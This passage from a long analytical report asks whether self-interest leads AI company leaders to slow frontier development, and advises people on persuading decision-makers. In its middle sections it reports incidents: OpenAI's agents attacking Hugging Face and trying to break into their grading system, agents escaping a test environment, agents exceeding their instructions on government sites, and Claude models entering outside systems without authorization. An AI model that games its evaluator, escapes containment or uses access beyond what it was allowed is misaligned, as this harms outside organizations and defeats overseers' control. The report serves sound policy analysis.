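| Nuclear power | People near a plant, and every utility's business | Obvious after 1979 | A little | Inspected and graded one another | Federal regulator, insurer, protesters |
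| Ozone | Everyone, gradually | Measurable, and clear by 1988 | Yes, but mostly as a delay | Phased out CFCs | Treaty, trade limits, payments |
| Airliners | Passengers and crew, and the companies' sales | Obvious after a crash, hidden before it | Yes | Cut accidents greatly, but failed on the MAX | Regulators, courts, passengers |
| Soviet germ weapons | Workers and nearby towns, possibly everyone | Known inside the program, hidden outside | Yes at home, but it left the rival's program alone | Carried on | Too little until 1989 |

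Where self-interest led to safer choices, people could see the danger, either in an accident or in measurements that were hard to dispute. The safer course also left them with most of what they wanted. Utilities went on selling electricity, DuPont went on selling refrigerants, and airlines sold far more tickets. These cases give more reason to expect self-interest to support steering AI development than to support a moratorium.

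In each of these industries, someone outside the companies could also penalize those that held out. None of the cases is a clear example of self-interest working alone. The atomic scientists had no outside check, but they never had to give anything up. Nixon and Reagan come closer, since both acted in the national interest without waiting for every rival. But each led a government, which can bind all of its own companies at once.

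The offshore oil industry allows a cleaner comparison, because many of the same companies work in both American and European waters, with much the same interest in avoiding disaster. Yet *Changing Business as Usual* reports that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters, and attributes the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. After a disaster in 1988, Britain began requiring companies to show in advance how they would control the hazards of each rig. The American industry's main lobby group resisted a similar rule for years, until the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

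### How the choice of cases biases the result

Most of these cases are famous because they ended well. Suppose 20 industries face a shared danger and only five restrain themselves. A writer who picks four of the successes and one failure will seem to show that restraint works 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

Self-interest also failed to prevent the collapse of Bear Stearns. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Bear Stearns badly misjudged its mortgage investments and collapsed in 2008, and the agency's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed". James Cayne, who had run the bank for years, had a very strong financial reason to avoid the collapse, because his shares had once been worth about $1 billion. He sold them for about $61 million.

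There is a bias in the other direction too, since a company that quietly drops a dangerous project rarely makes the news. But there is a risk in relying on the successes, because in each case people survived the warning and had years to act on it. The utilities reformed after a meltdown, and governments agreed to limit CFCs after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. A first accident with an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond, but smaller AI accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, could serve as warnings if they frighten decision-makers soon enough.

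## What AI companies have done when they saw the danger

By the end of 2026, the AI companies had experienced several smaller accidents of this kind. Their response is the most direct test of the self-interest argument. Leaders can sign a statement about extinction without giving anything up, so the better evidence is what their companies gave up, such as training time, revenue, secrecy or a lead over rivals.

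### Two tests in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab paused its training. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which released its first chatbot that November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He didn't promise to wait six months, though doing so might have required little change to OpenAI's plans.

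Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the risks on the models of the time, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A self-interested developer could reasonably make the same argument, since waiting doesn't help unless safety work makes progress. But the argument is also worrying, because Amodei already feared a civilization-scale catastrophe and, by this account, saw no way for a delay to make it less likely.

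The second test, about power, came on November 17, 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do it. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company so that people without a financial stake could overrule those who had one. Within days, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. A pending share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of the employees had a lot to lose if the company fell apart. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

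A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it, so it probably wasn't a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. Helen Toner, one of the four board members who fired him, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the firing can't be completely separated from safety. The episode is better evidence about the fifth assumption of the self-interest argument, that a frightened decision-maker has the power to act. A board that wanted to halt training would have met the same obstacle, because the staff could have taken their knowledge to Microsoft and continued there.

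A director who wants to stop a lab needs the support of much of its staff. In 2023 the staff wanted their chief executive back, but by 2026 many of them wanted a way to slow down.

### The summer of 2026

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a slowdown would need coordination. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement now signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, made the same point. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

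Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, made the self-interest argument almost word for word when he wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He added that nobody is willing to stop alone. This is the reasoning of players in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. The signatories did not commit their own companies to anything, though John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said in his comment that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

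In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei, citing an August investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI halted training after the attack became public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources to safety. These measures didn't stop its agents from escaping a secure test environment again in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company also disclosed that agents sent to search federal websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after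 agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that it had halted training of its latest models, its second halt. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

These were real interruptions to the work of a company in a close race, so they count as sacrifices. But they are weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI feared for their life. An airline would ground a plane that had lost a door even if its executives felt safe themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Stockton Rush had also been warned in writing, but unlike him, OpenAI's leaders saw a failure and survived it.

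### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first detailed plan from the head of a leading lab for slowing AI development. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks companies should pursue this recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He argued that a swarm with the same bad aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that every company should behave as if the incident had happened to it. His own company, Anthropic, has also reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*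 (Mascellino, 2026).

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so it needs government support.
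3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, hosting evaluators inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

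For the third step, Amodei thinks it would be easiest to agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, harder to agree on testing before release, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

The one step he took alone makes a company less secretive but does not slow it down. Both of the steps that would slow development depend on other people. He hopes for an extra year or two, but says that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. By his own rule, a slowdown without China would provide a year at most. A second year would require either a deal with Beijing or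 export controls that lengthen the lead.

### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of September 12. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share offering because it could do its safety work better as a private company.

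Talk like this would have made no difference in a plain prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it can change what each lab expects the others to do. However, sending a tweet didn't require anyone to give anything up.

Some leaders did not endorse a slowdown even in words. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it too. Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

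The most useful response came from an opponent, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (getting the state to write rules that protect your own business) or an election-season trick. Sacks presumably expected them to fail, but the test was fair. Altman had already conceded that OpenAI didn't need a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

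### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should keep them from hacking into other systems.
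- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

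It resembles the early nuclear industry's inspectorate, but it has no counterpart to the federal regulator that could shut down a plant. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan's model predicts it won't slow the race. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it within weeks of rejecting a slowdown, so they evidently didn't expect it to cause one.

OpenAI spent the same day presenting products to developers, among them a new personal assistant. Its second training halt was four days old.

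### What the companies gave up

Anthropic made more expensive commitments when Amodei published his second essay on November 30. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving. The company says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

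Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it at once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| When | What the company did | What prompted it | What it gave up |
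|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halted training | The attack on Hugging Face | Training time |
| September | OpenAI ruled out a 2026 share offering | Safety work, by Altman's account | Public investors' money for now, though it sought at least $30 billion privately |
| September | OpenAI halted training again | Further misbehavior by its agents | Training time |
| October | Anthropic let METR assess its research | Amodei's September commitment | Some secrecy |
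| November | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, by its account | Perhaps half of a three-month lead |
| November | Anthropic paused general release of frontier models | Inadequate safeguards against misuse | Sales |

Anthropic's delay is the strongest example here because no accident forced it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He has a point, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

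Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had slipped below the offer price of $83 the week before. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One morning's trading in a volatile new stock proves little. Still, if shareholders had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. Either they expect caution to protect the company's value, or they think the delay is too short to matter.

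Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait before each new generation of models is far too short. If there are six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it, as he supposes, the waits would give humanity 84 more days. He also thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

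Even 84 days overstates the delay, because research continues with the older model during the wait. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the older one does in 14 days what the new one would do in seven. The real delay is then seven days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would delay each generation by 45 days. If a generation normally takes four months, the 14-day wait makes it about 6% longer and the 90-day wait about 37% longer.

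Competition is the likely reason Amodei chose 14 days rather than a longer wait. A company that lost 45 days per generation to an unrestrained rival would use up a three-month lead in two generations. Concern for his own lifespan can't explain the choice. A man in his early forties with a yearly mortality of 0.3% has about a 0.07% chance of dying during a 90-day wait. If AI has a 20% chance of killing him, the wait serves his interest as long as it cuts that risk by at least 0.06 percentage points, a reduction that someone who believes in the danger at all could easily expect.

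Amodei defends staying in the race with what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the front shows that good practices are possible and pulls others toward them. He thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to superintelligence induces others to race there too, whatever its effect on their safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also admits that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence, which weakens the case for having to lead.

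### Whether anything slowed down

Measurements so far show no sign of a slowdown. METR tracks models' "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, they grow by about 30% during a six-week delay and by 9% in two weeks.

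The figure reflects training decisions made in the spring and summer more than those made in the autumn, because METR measured public models and companies decide how to train a model months before they release it. A November measurement is therefore unlikely to show Anthropic's November delay.

A month after Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing, the company's AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

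The company more or less agreed, saying in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

Doubling the speed of research far outweighs a six-week delay. A lab that works at twice its old pace for 46 weeks and stops for the other six still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Other capability research also continues during Anthropic's delay, so the true figure is probably higher.

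Large spending commitments also give AI companies' leaders a strong reason to keep any pause short, because a company that planned to slow down for long would struggle to pay for them. Anthropic's share offering was the largest on record, and its securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in November. OpenAI gave up a public offering but was seeking private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

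Evaluators have made a real start. METR had deep access to Anthropic in the autumn, and Amodei says embedded evaluators now work there. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where redactions had mattered.

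This is frustrating for outsiders, who have to take METR's word for a lot. But it may be about right for the race, because Armstrong and colleagues warn about rivals knowing each other's capabilities. Until the 14-day wait, METR had no promise about speed to check.

### Why they did what they did

Five explanations fit some of this record, and several could be true of one person. They differ in what they predict.

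| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for their own lives | They offer to slow more if rivals do | Amodei's 14 days alone, against 60 to 90 for everyone | OpenAI's leaders acted after accidents, having dismissed warnings |
| Fear of harsher law | They act when lawmakers threaten, and offer less than lawmakers want | The September promises came 51 days before elections | Amodei asked for binding law |
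| Market position | Leaders want limits and challengers resist them | Meta resisted | Musk agreed |
| Concern for others | They hold back where the danger falls mainly on the public | Anthropic's pause in releases | They go on building what they call an existential risk |
| Pressure from staff | They act after resignations and staff protests | The September essay followed a resignation | Amodei had signed the staff statement himself |

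Fear of harsher law best fits the timing of the companies' actions. Berkowitz argues that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. But if the companies only wanted to head off regulation, the accord was enough, since Trump had told them to police themselves. Anthropic then did more, and Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block his own company's training runs. By then the midterm elections had shifted power toward Democrats who favor restrictions, so he may have been trying to shape a law that he expected anyway.

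Sacks and China's state-run Global Times favor market position as the explanation. It has some force, since limiting the pace of development tends to preserve companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. It also fits Nvidia's opposition, because Nvidia sells the chips. But companies that seek regulatory capture usually want rules that burden small competitors, and Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Musk also agreed within an hour, though he had more to gain than most from catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic partly pass Sacks's own test, since both have now held back some work without a law, though he could fairly reply that they haven't held back much.

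Pressure from staff probably mattered at Anthropic. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a dire warning about AI, and the chief executives reached their agreement within days. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Amodei describes a gentler form of this pressure. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. A lab head who wants the best researchers therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, apart from the risk of extinction. But this pressure favors caution only while researchers care about it, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to bring Altman back.

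Concern for others and fear for oneself are the hardest motives to tell apart, because most of what protects the public from a hostile AI also protects the chief executive. The pause in releases is one case where they differ, since better safeguards against misuse mainly protect strangers from criminals with access to Claude and do little for Amodei if a model escapes his lab. The hijacked internet he feared in September would also mostly hurt other people. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is a serious statement to make in a legal document, but companies also include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

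The record gives little support to the idea that fear of death makes people who see the danger stop. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said that AI could be catastrophic, and all three are still building it. There is more support for the idea that frightened people will slow down if others do. Amodei's larger offer is conditional in this way, and so was Hassabis's answer at Davos in January. But a leader who cared only about market share would make the same offer, since he would lose little ground to competitors if everyone were limited.

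What happens in January should help to tell them apart. Anthropic has slowed down a little, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model what matters next is whether the follower slows down once it has caught up. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. If OpenAI uses the six weeks to pull ahead, Anthropic would restart on schedule if it cared only about its market position. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

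## Putting the case to a decision-maker

Most research on persuading people with warnings concerns students and patients, not ministers or company heads. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI. Anyone making the self-interest argument to someone in power therefore has to rely on evidence from health campaigns, opinion tests and a few historical cases.

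### What frightening messages achieve

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behavior by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. The typical recipient was therefore persuaded more than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

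Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they also told people that they could act or that acting would help, and 0.21 when they didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired, but highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones.

These averages probably overstate how well the method works. In samples from the general population, the effect was only 0.14. Intentions are also easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behavior. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

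### Choose a harm within the person's own horizon

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, messages that described a danger as severe had an effect size of 0.23, compared with 0.39 for those that also stressed the recipient's own risk. A minister who thinks superintelligence is decades away could still worry about AI agents disabling the country's payment systems before the next election.

The public also responds more to dangers close to home. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages, shown four at a time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study only compared the messages with each other, so warnings of extinction may still have some effect. Company heads also have little selfish reason to slow down to protect other people's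 jobs. Children are a better subject, since company heads have them too. In a very small 1965 experiment included in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive, while a threat to the listener himself had the opposite effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of their own death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of that theory and found no support for them. They estimated an average effect of −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it should worry anyone who plans to talk to the head of an AI lab, because building AI is surely a source of pride for the people who lead the field.

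A personal story can make a remote danger easier to imagine. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write stories about how a policy risk would affect their own lives. It warns that extra detail can make a story less believable, and that a story about one person may not change people's views of the system behind the problem.

### Name an action within their power

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what a message should say about action. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 if they said that the recommended action worked, and 0.18 if they said nothing about this. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference. A company head already knows how to delay a training run, so the time is better spent on why a delay would reduce the danger. (For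 messages about the environment or society, which are perhaps closest to AI risk, the average effect was only 0.06.)

Fear appeals also work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, with effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21 in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. It is therefore better to ask for a single decision that binds the company later than to ask it to "be more careful", which takes new effort every day.

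Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports proposing specific measures. The research firm ran focus groups in July and August in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. Conservatives were more receptive to measures such as government testing or a "kill switch" than to "more regulation".

| Decision-maker | A harm they might live to face | One decision to request | A sign that they meant it |
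|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | The company's agents attack a hospital | Give outside evaluators the power to stop a training run | They accept a stop when a rival is close |
| Board member | A disaster after the board ignored a warning | Require written safety approval before each large run | The board holds up a launch |
| Researcher | Their own model escapes | Refuse to train it until it passes an agreed test | They risk their job |
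| Minister | A major AI attack before the next election | Fund inspections and open talks with a rival state | They spend money or oppose colleagues |

### Show why rivals might follow

Some conservative men in Engagious' groups feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They objected to acting alone, and a more vivid description of the catastrophe would not have answered that objection.

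The stag-hunt model shows how to choose between presenting more evidence of danger and more evidence about the rival. Suppose a listener puts the risk of doom at 20% and the chance that the rival would pause at 30%. He considers doom nine times as bad as losing the race, and winning a gain of the same size as that loss. He would need to be 44% confident that the rival would pause before he would pause himself, so he builds. He would change his mind if that confidence rose above 44%, or if his estimate of the risk rose above 27%.

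How easy a decision-maker is to persuade depends on how much he has already heard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among self-described experts, but there were only ten of them and just two changed their answers. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study. Still, the results suggest that a briefing will do more to change the mind of a minister who is new to the subject than that of a lab head who has heard the case many times.

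Technical experts haven't always heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic safety ideas, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. With someone who knows the arguments well, it makes more sense to bring up a rival's public offer to slow down, such as one of those made in September 2026, and ask what proof would make it believable.

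### Use evidence from their own systems

Engagious' first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" without giving a figure. The firm changed other parts of the script too, so the account of the attack may not explain the whole effect.

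Officials also reacted to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions about it and OpenAI's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bernie Sanders, on the Senate's left, planned a bipartisan briefing.

A company head should see records from the company's own models wherever possible, since another lab's accident is easy to blame on that lab. Asking the company head beforehand what result would worry them makes it harder for them to dismiss that result if the models later produce it.

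### Choose a messenger they trust

Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't test how much the messenger matters because too few studies described the messenger. An informal survey of about 500 Americans, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, found that the argument from expert opinion did worst of those tested. "Leading scientists are worried" may therefore be a weak opening, though campaigners often use it.

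Security officials may be more persuasive to a government. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and a member of the House of Lords cited his warning when questioning ministers, according to the House of Lords Library. A company head would probably be more convinced by a senior engineer who would lose money from a delay than by a campaigner.

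Outsiders can still get legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators on behalf of a think tank. Compared with an email about the think tank, stories about AI raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes much less commitment than voting for a law.

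### Look for costly acts

The campaign group ControlAI has done more than almost anyone to brief politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and García Martínez has since doubled the number. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* reports that more than 200 parliamentarians have been briefed and more than 110 British lawmakers recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. By July 2026 the campaign had over 125 supporters, according to Fortune.

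Meetings seem to work much better than emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the public won only five to ten of these supporters.

But a lawmaker gives up almost nothing by signing, and even people who sign a demand may not expect anyone to meet it. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 early signatories of the 2023 pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023), and almost none had much hope of a pause. Some signed for other reasons, such as to help cautious companies justify their caution.

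A persuader should agree with the decision-maker on a specific action and a deadline before the meeting ends. If the deadline passes and the decision-maker has not spent money, delayed anything or annoyed an ally, the appeal has probably failed, even if the conversation was friendly.

### Reagan in 1983

Ronald Reagan is the best-known case of a leader whom fear may have changed. In October 1983 he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* for October 10 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In the rest of the passage, reprinted by Gizmodo, he concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He took the film as support for the policy he already had.

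In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the move to nuclear war. The Soviets may have mistaken it for preparation for a real attack. On November 18, Reagan's defense secretary and top general briefed him on the American war plan. According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, Reagan learned that even a winnable war would kill at least 60 million people. In his diary entry for that day, he called the briefing "most sobering" and wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Americans should tell them, without going soft, that nobody intended one. He still planned to use the film to defend existing policy when it aired two days later to about 100 million viewers.

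In January 1984 Reagan gave a speech calling for dialogue with Moscow. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), attributes this to the frights of the previous autumn. Others point out that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years and had met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983. Historians also disagree about how frightened the Soviets were. Bangor Daily News (2013) reported that newly published archives pointed to a real war scare, but the historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer. Reagan didn't know of any danger during the exercise, according to the Heritage Foundation's review of *1983* and *The Brink*. The treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power.

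The diary is weak evidence that fear changed American policy, but it does show that Reagan wanted a stronger deterrent when he pictured the catastrophe and wanted to reassure his rival when he realized that his rival was frightened too. A minister who believes that Beijing wants superintelligence whatever the consequences might similarly learn more from good evidence of Chinese fears than from another account of how everyone could die.

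### When a warning speeds up the race

To explain why superintelligence could kill everyone, a speaker has to explain how powerful it would be, and the listener may remember only the power.

Suppose a general puts the risk of doom at 5%. Winning the race is worth 10 to him and doom is worth −90, so building alone has an expected payoff of 5. A briefing raises his estimate of the risk to 15%. If nothing else changed, the payoff would fall to −5 and he would prefer a joint pause. But the briefing also convinces him that the winner would dominate the world, so winning is now worth 30. The payoff rises to 12, which makes him more eager to build than he was before the briefing, even though he is also more afraid of doom.

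The scientists who warned Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb could not take the warning back once the German danger had gone. Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues abroad to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard, which warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and hinted that Germany was working on them. The letter asked for faster research, not restraint. It led at first only to a committee and $6,000, and a British report in 1941 did more to start the full program. In July 1945, after Germany's surrender, Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached President Truman.

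OpenAI is a closer parallel, because its founders already feared the technology they set out to build. In a May 2015 email, later made public through their legal dispute, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the new lab aim to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. By September 2017 the fear extended to members of the group itself. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator.

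The emails show how a frightened person can wrongly conclude that if nobody can stop AI from being built, they had better build it first. They don't prove that warnings caused the race, since Google was already building AI and others might have competed with it for money. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, doubted that warnings could compete with a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the person that delivers" artificial general intelligence.

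### How to notice this early, and what to say instead

A listener's questions show which part of the warning they have absorbed. It is a good sign if they ask "How would we know if they had stopped?" and a bad sign if they ask "How soon could we have it?", "How far ahead are they?" or "Who else knows about this?" A simple test is to ask the listener to describe the day after their own side wins. If they describe their country or company in charge, they have not understood the danger of losing control, and the speaker should return to it before the meeting ends. If they later request more computing power but no new money for inspections, that is also a clear warning sign.

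| Wording that advertises the prize | Wording that keeps the danger in view |
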